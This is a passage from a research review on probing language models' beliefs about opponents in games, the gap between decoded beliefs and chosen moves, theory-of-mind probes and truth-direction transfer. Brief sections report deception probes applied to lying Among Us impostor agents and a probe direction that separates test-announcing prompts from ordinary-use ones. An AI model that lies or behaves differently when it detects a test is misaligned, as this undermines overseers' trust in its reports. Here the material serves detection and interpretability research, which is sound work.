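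The 95% figure means that the decoded belief identifies the better action in about 95% of games. It does not measure how badly the models play. Let D be the difference in average payoff between the better action and the worse one, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the better action. A best response to the decoded belief gains (1 − p)D over the model's own play if it picks the better action, and loses pD if it picks the worse one. It therefore counts as a gain whenever the belief points to the better action, even if the model already played that action with probability 0.99.

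The models played at temperature zero. Sobotka and colleagues report that their conclusion doesn't change when they use the most probable action instead of the probabilities. But the share of games with a gain must be much lower under that comparison, because a game can't show a gain when the model's top choice is already right.

The average payoffs give a better measure of the loss. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the payoff improvement possible from always choosing the better action rather than choosing at random. This corresponds to giving the better action an average probability of about 0.67, with each game weighted by how much the choice affects the payoff.

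### How much of the gain needs a belief?

A player can do well in these games without knowing anything about the opponent. It can ignore the history, assume that the opponent plays A half the time, and pick the action with the higher average payoff. This rule is always right in the half of games where one action is better whatever the opponent does, and it is right about 72% of the time in the rest. The table compares the rule with the study's results, assuming uniformly random payoffs and opponent strategies, as in the probing experiment.

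| How the player chooses | Games with the better action | Distance covered from random to best play |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 0% |
| Llama's own play | Not stated | 34% |
| Best response to a randomly invented belief | 82% | 76% |
| Best response to a 50/50 belief | 86% | 87% |
| Best response to Llama's decoded belief | About 95% | 98% |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 100% | 100% |

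A player who responds correctly to even a randomly invented belief plays much better than Llama. The 50/50 rule alone would achieve about 79% of the possible improvement over Llama's play, compared with 96.2% for the decoded belief. Most of Llama's loss therefore comes from failing to compare the payoffs, which it could have done without estimating the opponent's strategy.

The remaining gain does require information about the opponent, but the model may not have worked it out. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled games, and the linear predictor on raw observations estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. Playing the best response to that predictor's estimates would probably earn nearly as much without using any activations.

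The test shows that information about the opponent was available when the model chose its move. It is weaker evidence that the model formed an accurate estimate and then failed to use it.

Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern with stated beliefs. This avoids the problem of a trained probe because the model produces the estimate itself. The payoff comparison is still a problem, since a program that plays the best response to even a poor stated belief can beat the model's own play. To check whether the model uses its belief, researchers could test only games where the best response to that belief differs from the best response to a 50/50 belief. In those games, a model that uses its belief should depart from the best response to 50/50.

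### A preference for the letter A

Part of the loss comes from a preference for the letter A that is unrelated to the game. When the best response to the decoded belief was A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best response was B, the probability the model gave B was much lower and varied widely. When Sobotka and colleagues listed B before A, the extra probability stayed with the letter A instead of moving to the first action listed, so they call this an action-letter bias.

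A strong letter bias can hide a belief's effect on the model's scores. Suppose the bias adds 2.2 to the log-odds of A, and the belief adds 1 when it favours A and subtracts 1 when it favours B. The model then plays A with probability 0.96 or 0.77, respectively. At temperature zero it chooses A both times, so the belief appears to have no effect. Researchers could cancel the bias by asking for the move twice, with the payoffs attached to opposite letters, and averaging the log-odds for each action.

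Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias, and the model gave B a higher probability when B was the best response. But across 2,000 matrix games, 2,000 poker hands and 300 games of The Chameleon, comparing the original prompts with those that included the belief, the model did not consistently earn higher payoffs with either.

The added belief did change the models' action probabilities substantially, which Sobotka and colleagues take as evidence that beliefs in the prompt influence play more strongly than internal ones. Some of this change could come from adding any statement that mentions the opponent's actions and the letters A and B, whatever its content. Adding a false belief would be a useful control. If the model uses the statement's content, its move should shift towards the best response to the false belief, and its payoff should fall in games where that response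 is wrong.

Improvement may be inconsistent because a model that reads a good estimate of the opponent's strategy still has to multiply it by the payoffs and compare the results. If it fails at that step, a more accurate belief will not help much.

### Where the belief and the move appear

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether an accurate estimate could appear in a middle layer and disappear before the model chooses its move. They trained probes at successive layers to predict the latent variable, the model's stated belief and its next action. Probes on late layers were often the most accurate for all three, so the information about the opponent was still available in the layers where the action formed.

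Across layers, the next action became easier to predict gradually, while the latent variable often became readable in sudden steps. In Llama, for example, decoding accuracy for the opponent's type jumped around layer 30, and prediction of the action improved between layers 35 and 40. This order is expected if the belief influenced the move, but it could also arise if the model computed the two separately and finished the belief earlier.

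The researchers also measured the correlation between the decoded probability that the opponent plays A and the probability that the model plays A. It stayed below 0.15 for Llama and Qwen3, and below 0.4 for gpt-oss. They point out that optimal play would produce a low correlation here, because the payoffs differ from game to game. A stronger belief that the opponent will play A favours playing A in games that reward matching the opponent and B in games that reward mismatching, so the two effects cancel out across many games.

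A more useful test would take the payoffs into account. Let X be the extra payoff from choosing A over B when the opponent plays A, and Y the extra payoff when the opponent plays B. If the model believes that the opponent plays A with probability b, the advantage of choosing A is

Y + b(X − Y).

A higher b should therefore raise the model's preference for A when X is larger than Y, and lower it when X is smaller. Researchers could check for this pattern while holding the payoffs fixed. This test would show whether the belief affects the move, even in a model that compares payoffs poorly or prefers one letter.

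### Better moves with a less readable type

The models chose the best move most often in the condition where their beliefs about the opponent's type were hardest to decode. In the version of the hop experiment with payoffs in every prompt, Sobotka and colleagues measured how often each model picked the best response to the opponent's true type. Both this rate and decoding accuracy fell from one hop to two. At three hops, where decoding accuracy was lowest, the rate rose to 0.94 for Llama and 0.86 for Qwen3, above their one-hop rates.

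The researchers suggest that the three-hop prompt may be easier to act on because it states no candidate strategies, while the one-hop prompt states two and the two-hop prompt states four. They hypothesize that the models might choose directly from the payoffs and the observed actions, without first identifying the opponent's type, and that the extra strategies in the other prompts might also mislead the models.

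Another explanation comes from the earlier calculation for the printed three-hop prompt. When either type plays its equilibrium strategy, the model's two actions are equally good, each earning an average of 6.37 points against the first type and 6.14 against the second. No belief about the type can improve the choice in this game, so the best-response rate depends on how the researchers scored ties, which they do not explain.

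When the opponent's equilibrium strategy is always the same action, the model has a clear best response, but it is easy to find. The history shows the opponent repeating one action, so the model only has to pick the higher payoff against it. The high three-hop rates therefore do not show that the models play well despite a poor belief when the belief matters.

### Closed models and larger games

The payoff gap was much smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, one of the closed models. The best response to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, but in 28.1% in games with three. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that newer models are closing the gap in the simplest games, but that it reappears in even slightly larger ones.

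These figures are hard to compare with the 95% for the open models. When a model puts nearly all of its probability on one action, a noticeable gain is possible only if that action is wrong, but when it spreads its probability across actions, a noticeable gain is possible in almost every game.

Beliefs about the opponent also matter more often in larger games. With random payoffs, half of the games with two actions per player have one action that is best whatever the opponent does, but only one ninth of the games with three actions do. If GPT-5.4 mini made mistakes only in the remaining games, where the best action depends on the opponent's strategy, its error rate in them would be about 17% with two actions and 32% with three. The gap would still grow, but it would roughly double rather than more than triple.

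GPT-5.4 mini also showed the letter bias, although it favoured B. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed little of it.

### Do moves follow stated beliefs?

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested the link between belief and action without activations. They had three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five two-player games, including two forms of poker and Liar's Dice. At every decision, they asked the model for a move and, in a separate conversation, for its belief about the hidden information. They then checked whether the move was a best response to the stated belief, counting any action tied for best as correct.

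Without memory of earlier hands, the models gave 39–53% of their probability to such an action, compared with 36–38% for a player choosing at random. The random player's figure varied by game, from 12% in Liar's Dice to 50% in the simplest poker game, so the raw percentages mean little without it.

Some models also repeated the same action whatever the state of the game, which makes any agreement between action and belief coincidental. Kingston and colleagues therefore looked separately at settings where the action usually responded to the state. In those settings, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen2.5 and 17 above for Mistral-Nemo, but 4 below for OLMo-2. The Mistral and OLMo figures each come from only four combinations of game and opponent.

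These results suggest a weak link between stated beliefs and moves in two of the models, and none in the third. But the belief prompt specified an opponent that could not be exploited, while the move prompt did not describe the opponent. A model could therefore assume different opponents in the two conversations, act consistently on each assumption, and still fail the test.

Evidence from written reasoning points to a stronger link. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* extended its analysis from a single Prisoner's Dilemma example to 250 games, 50 against each of five types of opponent. After every sentence of reasoning, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the opponent's strategy and its own next move. For all five types, changes in the model's belief about the opponent's strategy predicted later changes in its move better than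 the reverse.

The belief typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, and 88% of the way through against one that copied the model's previous move. The chosen action settled later, at 98%. In most conditions, the model was more likely to choose the best action when it had identified the opponent correctly.

This remains a correlation, and the model could sometimes play well without the right belief. Against an opponent that played at random, the model identified the strategy only 26% of the time but gave the best action a probability of 0.87. Defecting is the best reply to random play, and it already tended to defect when it was unsure.

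### The dispute over the belief-action gap

Steering may have only a weak effect on the model's moves because the model holds an accurate belief but is bad at turning it into an action. Alternatively, the model may act on a broader representation of the opponent, and the probe's direction captures only part of it. In that case, steering fails because researchers are changing features the model doesn't use to choose its move, or aren't changing enough of the ones it does use.

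Sobotka and colleagues reply that the difference matters little for their claim. They argue that when the model chooses its action, it has an accurate estimate that later components can easily read. If the representation that governs the action does not make full use of this estimate, the model has still failed to turn available information into good play. They regard an incomplete connection between the two representations as one possible cause of the gap. They add that the payoff test does not use steering, so its result holds whatever the probe's direction captures, and that the gap also appears with the model's stated beliefs.

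The reply successfully defends a claim about wasted information by defining the gap to include any failure to use what a probe can recover, even if the model has never combined that information into an estimate. A later component could in principle read the probe's direction, but training may never have given it the weights to do so. Elazar and colleagues found this kind of unused information in BERT.

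The payoff test is also less decisive than the reply suggests, because most of the possible improvement requires no belief about the opponent. The test does support the view that the models are poor at choosing a best response. But a model with no estimate of the opponent's strategy would fail in the same way, so the failure cannot show that the models have such an estimate and do not use it.

The two interpretations also call for different remedies. If the model is bad at turning its beliefs into moves, training it to compare expected payoffs should help. If the probe misses part of what the model uses to choose moves, the first step is to find a better description of the model's belief.

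Measuring how much the model's play changes between the ordinary game and the contrast would help to separate two cases. The contrast shows how the model responds to a different opponent, not how an ideal player would. If its play barely changes, the model makes little use of the evidence, and steering has almost no change to reproduce. If its play changes a lot but steering reproduces little of the change, the evidence must be reaching the action through something that the probe's direction does not capture. The share of trials in which steering helped cannot distinguish these cases, but the action probabilities used to calculate it could.

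## Transfer to other settings, and when an estimate counts as a belief

A probe that finds an opponent's strategy in one game may fail in another, even if the language model estimates the strategy equally well in both. This limits what researchers can learn about settings where they don't know the correct answers and must rely on a probe trained elsewhere. It also affects whether a decoded estimate counts as a belief, because one proposed standard requires the same representation to work across many subjects.

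### Retraining a probe or reusing it

When Sobotka and colleagues renamed the actions, reordered the prompt or turned the games into business problems, they retrained the probes on the new prompts. Stable accuracy after retraining shows that the information is still linearly readable, but not that the model encodes it along the same direction each time. Testing that would require training a probe on one version of a game, freezing it and scoring it on another. Sobotka and colleagues report no such test.

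Suppose the opponent plays A with probability 0.63 and the original prompt lists A first. The model might encode the probability of A or the probability of the first action listed. Both are 0.63 in the original prompt, but if a new prompt lists B first, the probability of the first action becomes 0.37. A retrained probe would learn to output 0.63 in either case. A frozen probe would output 0.63 if the model encodes the probability of A and 0.37 if it encodes the probability of the first action, so its output would show which one the model encodes.

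A frozen probe can also fail when the model's encoding has not changed, because the probe's constant term depends partly on how common each type was in the training games. In the two-type game with an even prior, the probe outputs 0.72 for type 2 after A, B, A. If only one opponent in ten is type 2 in the new setting, the correct probability is 0.22. The new prior lowers the correct log-odds by 2.2 in every game. The frozen probe would therefore still rank the games correctly and keep its AUC, but its log loss would get worse. Refitting only the constant would fix this and take far fewer labels than retraining the whole probe.

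Karvonen's chess study comes closer to a frozen test, because it applied the skill probe to games that began with random moves. But random moves have no Elo rating, so there was no true value to compare with the probe's output.

Outside games, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a direction depends on the wording of the prompts. In ten open models with up to 7 billion parameters, Noël looked for a direction that separates prompts announcing a test from prompts describing ordinary use. Noël wrapped six wordings of each kind around the same task text, giving 36 pairs, and took the difference between the average activations for each pair.

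Two directions computed from the same pair of wordings on different halves of the tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Noël also applied the directions unchanged to a separate set of 400 prompts. Across four models of one family, the correlation between model size and the score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82, depending only on how the ordinary-use prompt was worded. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but in two other families the correlation was also positive for some wordings and negative for others.

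These directions came from prompts that announce a test, so they may depend on wording more than a probe trained on a hidden card would. Still, a game study that ranks models using a single prompt could be measuring how each model reacts to that prompt.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Before choosing a clue in The Chameleon, a player who knows the secret word has to judge how much the chameleon has worked out. That judgment is a belief about another player's belief. Researchers have looked for such beliefs mostly using short stories, where the text determines what each character thinks.

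Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or misses it. They followed the story with a statement about the milk and labelled the statement twice, from Noor's point of view and from that of an onlooker who knows everything.

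| Story | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True for Noor and the onlooker | False for Noor and the onlooker |
| Noor misses the swap | False for Noor, true for the onlooker | True for Noor, false for the onlooker |

They trained linear probes on the activations of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, in Mistral-7B. Probes on many heads could predict the onlooker's view. On the character's view, most did no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

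A probe could not reach that accuracy with a weighted sum of two facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. Noor agrees with the onlooker when she sees the swap and disagrees when she misses it, so such a sum can classify at most three of the table's four cases correctly, or 75% if they are equally common. Heads whose probes score above 80% must therefore carry some combination of the two facts beyond a weighted sum. As with an opponent's type, that combination could still come from generic mixing in a large network rather than from an estimate of what Noor thinks.

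Zhu and colleagues then steered the model towards a case in which the character's belief is true from the character's point of view but false from the onlooker's. They measured how often the model answered a scenario correctly both when the character saw the change and when the character missed it. For Mistral, this share rose from 31% to 58%, while steering in random directions had almost no effect. For a second model, DeepSeek-7B, it rose only from 37% to 38%, because steering made the model much better on stories with a mistaken character but worse on the others.

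The same vector is added for every story, so it carries no information about whether the character saw the change. It may correct a general bias towards the onlooker's view. Suppose the model's log-odds for answering "almond milk" are 3 when Noor sees the swap and 1 when she misses it. The model answers "almond milk" both times and is wrong in the second story. Subtracting 2 from both gives 1 and −1, so both answers become correct. If so, the model already distinguished the two stories, but not strongly enough to overcome its bias.

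### Does the direction carry over to other questions?

Zhu and colleagues also tested transfer. Their original task was to infer a character's belief from what the character saw, and they used the directions from that task unchanged on two others. One was to predict what the character would do next, and the other was to infer the character's belief from what the character did. This last task is the closest to poker, where a player infers hidden information from an opponent's action.

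| Model and task | No steering | Random direction | Transferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, predict the action | 26% | 26% | 33% |
| Mistral, infer the belief from the action | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| DeepSeek, predict the action | 31% | 29% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, infer the belief from the action | 29% | 32% | 28% |

A scenario again counts as correct only if the model answers both versions correctly. Random guessing between the two options would get both right 25% of the time, so even the improved scores are low. Steering left Mistral below chance at inferring a belief from an action and did not help DeepSeek. The direction affects the answers to new questions, but the evidence that it improves reasoning about beliefs comes mainly from predicting actions.

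This tests steering, not a frozen probe. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task and found that the best heads and their directions were similar across tasks, so it is plausible that a frozen probe would work. But all three tasks use the same collection of stories, so success would not show that the probe works on unfamiliar text.

Later studies also found these representations but differ on how stable they are. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues added control tasks and concluded that the belief representations were not just a by-product of having many activations to fit. They also found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could impair the representations. The workshop version, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), reports that the representations were sensitive even to prompt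 changes that should help the model. Larger and fine-tuned models had better representations. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the probing to models that also process images and video, and again found attention heads from which a linear probe could separate combinations of beliefs.

A character's belief in these stories follows from the text, so there is no uncertainty to represent. In a game, the dealer's record contains the cards but not what each player thinks about them. If every player is a language model, researchers could create a label for the chameleon's belief by asking it for the probability of each possible secret word. They could then train a probe on another player's activations to predict those probabilities. The baseline would be a predictor that uses only the public clues, since the chameleon's belief depends on them.

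Even a good estimate of another player's belief may not improve play. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting in words what someone thinks) from functional theory of mind (acting in line with that prediction). It notes that literal theory of mind does not always lead to functional theory of mind.

### Roles that the player already knows

Games with secret roles seem to offer a direct test of beliefs about hidden information. In Among Us, most players are crewmates who complete tasks, while a few impostors secretly eliminate them (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote to eject someone. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built a version for language models in 2025, and other researchers have since used it to test probes and steering.

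These experiments mostly concern a role or intention that the player already knows. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests deception probes on statements from Among Us meetings. Each statement is labelled with the speaker's role, which the prompt states, and with a second model's judgement of whether the statement is false, given what the speaker knew. The data contain 1,616 statements for each of the four combinations of role and judgement, so a probe that detected only the speaker's role would be right 50% of the time about whether a statement was false. This balance helps to separate lying from being an impostor, but neither label is something the speaker has to infer.

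The same is true of *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), in which researchers steered the two impostors towards honesty. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with another. This large effect comes from changing how the impostors behave, not what anyone believes about the other players.

To study inference, researchers would need activations from crewmates, labelled with the role of another player. In a game with seven players, two of them impostors, a crewmate who knows nothing else should give every other player a 1/3 probability of being an impostor. Researchers should leave out crewmates who have witnessed a killing, since they can identify an impostor from memory. The chameleon-identity probe in the central study is closer to this design, if its activations came from ordinary players.

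### Truth probes and negation

Researchers have tested frozen probes more extensively on truth than on games. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones failed on simple variations such as negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined this layer by layer. Its probes, trained on simple statements without "not", were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

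An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every false statement above the true ones, whereas a probe with no information would score 0.5. One explanation is that the early layers encode whether the things in a sentence belong together. A probe that detects this would score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, and "Paris is not in Spain" as false. A game probe could make a similar mistake if the game history contained "the opponent did not play A" instead of "the opponent played B".

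*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. According to *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), later work has found consistent truth directions in more capable models. But adding context to a statement changed the direction and size of the vectors that separate true from false, by amounts that varied across layers.

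In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. Ending every conversation with the same added phrase, which asked the model to think about truth and lies, improved the results considerably. Each game prompt in the central study also ends with a standard request for a move, which may make a probe more reliable within one game than in a free-flowing negotiation.

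A probe can also learn the wrong target without any drop in its score on test examples like those it was trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies cases where the instructions tie the prescribed answer to the truth, so a probe trained on them cannot distinguish the two. A probe trained on mixed contexts, where the code linking truth to answers varied, recovered the truth with an AUC of 1.000 in the final layer of the main model tested. This training required labelled examples in which truth and answer disagreed.

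In poker, a belief that the opponent has a strong card usually goes with a plan to fold, so a probe for the card might detect the plan instead. The matrix games in the central study largely avoid this problem because their payoffs are random, so the best move for a given belief varies from game to game.

### Four criteria for belief

These failures raise the question of when a probe's output counts as the model's belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The table applies them to games.

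| Criterion | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: estimates match the truth where it is known | Opponents given a 0.72 chance of being type 2 are type 2 about 72% of the time | They are type 2 only 30% of the time |
| Coherence: estimates fit together | Two opponents have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 of holding the 18 | The probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, although only one player can hold it |
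| Uniformity: one representation works across subjects | One probe finds the opponent's strategy in matrix games and in poker | Each game needs its own probe |
| Use: the model relies on the representation when it acts | Steering towards "the opponent favours A" leads to A when matching pays and B when mismatching pays | The move stays the same, or shifts towards A in both games |

Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because a probe can be coherent without any information about the opponent. For example, if a probe outputs 1 for any statement containing "not" and 0 for any other, its outputs for "the opponent favours A" and "the opponent does not favour A" always sum to 1, as probabilities should. Similarly, the softmax in a linear probe always makes the probabilities of the 20 cards sum to 1. The two-opponent example is a better test, since separate probes for each opponent could easily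 break the rule.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone is not enough, because researchers can check it only where they have labels. A representation that works uniformly across many subjects gives some reason to trust it in a new one. They treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to fall between the extremes. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief do not require an internal representation. If beliefs depend only on behaviour, a model that consistently bets as if its opponent were weak believes that the opponent is weak, whatever a probe finds.

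The central study provides the least evidence on the uniformity criterion, because Sobotka and colleagues trained separate probes for each model and target. They did measure coherence, which declined as games went on, and they tested use by steering, which had limited effects.

### Accuracy as the criterion in games

Sobotka and colleagues reply that the criteria of coherence, uniformity and use partly compensate for problems with labels, and that games do not have these problems. They therefore use accuracy as the main criterion and count whatever estimate a linear probe recovers as an internal belief. They explicitly set aside what "belief" means in cognitive science.

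The definition is useful in practice because it lets researchers measure how much a model could know about its opponent before they ask whether the model uses that information. If the definition required the model to use an estimate, an accurate estimate that the model ignored would not count as a belief, and there would be no belief-action gap to study.

But the definition makes it hard to detect a mistaken belief. Suppose a model confuses the two types in every game. After A, B, A, it stores log-odds of −0.96 for type 2 instead of +0.96, and it plays the best response to that estimate. A probe trained on the true types would learn to reverse the sign and output a probability of 0.72 for type 2. The researchers would see an accurate belief and a poor move, and would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to act on its belief, when it had acted on a false one.

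In ordinary speech, a belief can be false, as Noor's belief about the milk is. Zhu and colleagues could decode it because they labelled what Noor would think, not what was in the pitcher. To decode a model's own beliefs, researchers could train a probe on games where the model is very likely to be right, then apply it unchanged to games with a misleading prompt, such as one that states the wrong strategy for each type. If the probe tracks the model's view, its output should be wrong in the way the prompt implies.

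The definition also covers information that the model may never have turned into an estimate, such as a record of the opponent's moves. Calling this information a belief suggests that the model has drawn a conclusion from it, but accuracy cannot show that it has.

### When nobody can label the hidden information

Outside games, the reply's main premise fails. A seller's secret lowest acceptable price, for example, may never become known exactly. If the seller refuses 800 dollars and accepts 900, the limit probably lies between the two, though the refusal could have been a bluff. Researchers can train a probe on such a range by minimising the negative logarithm of the total probability it gives to prices inside the range. If that probability is 0.4, the loss is 0.92. The loss measures accuracy only roughly, and deals that fall through may provide no upper limit.

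Some hidden quantities have no true value. For example, a seller may start negotiating without a lowest price in mind and settle on one in response to the offers. A simulated negotiation can avoid this problem by having a program draw the seller's lowest price, but this makes the simulation less like a real negotiation.

Researchers who trained a probe on simulated negotiations and applied it unchanged to real ones would depend on the kind of transfer that failed for truth probes in early layers. Coherence tests would not reveal whether the probe's outputs were completely reversed. If a probe gives a probability of 0.8 that the seller's limit is above 850 dollars and 0.2 that it is below, the swapped probabilities also sum to 1. Steering could help detect a reversal. If the model uses the estimate, pushing a buyer's estimate of the limit upwards should raise its offers. If the offers fell,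 the direction might be reversed, but a lack of change would be ambiguous.

A few labelled cases would show more directly whether the probe is reversed. Suppose 20 sellers agree to reveal afterwards whether their limit was above 850 dollars. A probe that is right 80% of the time would classify about 16 of them correctly. A reversed one would classify about 4 correctly, and would get 10 or more right less than 1% of the time. Twenty cases are therefore enough to detect a reversal of this size, but far too few to check whether the probabilities are well calibrated.
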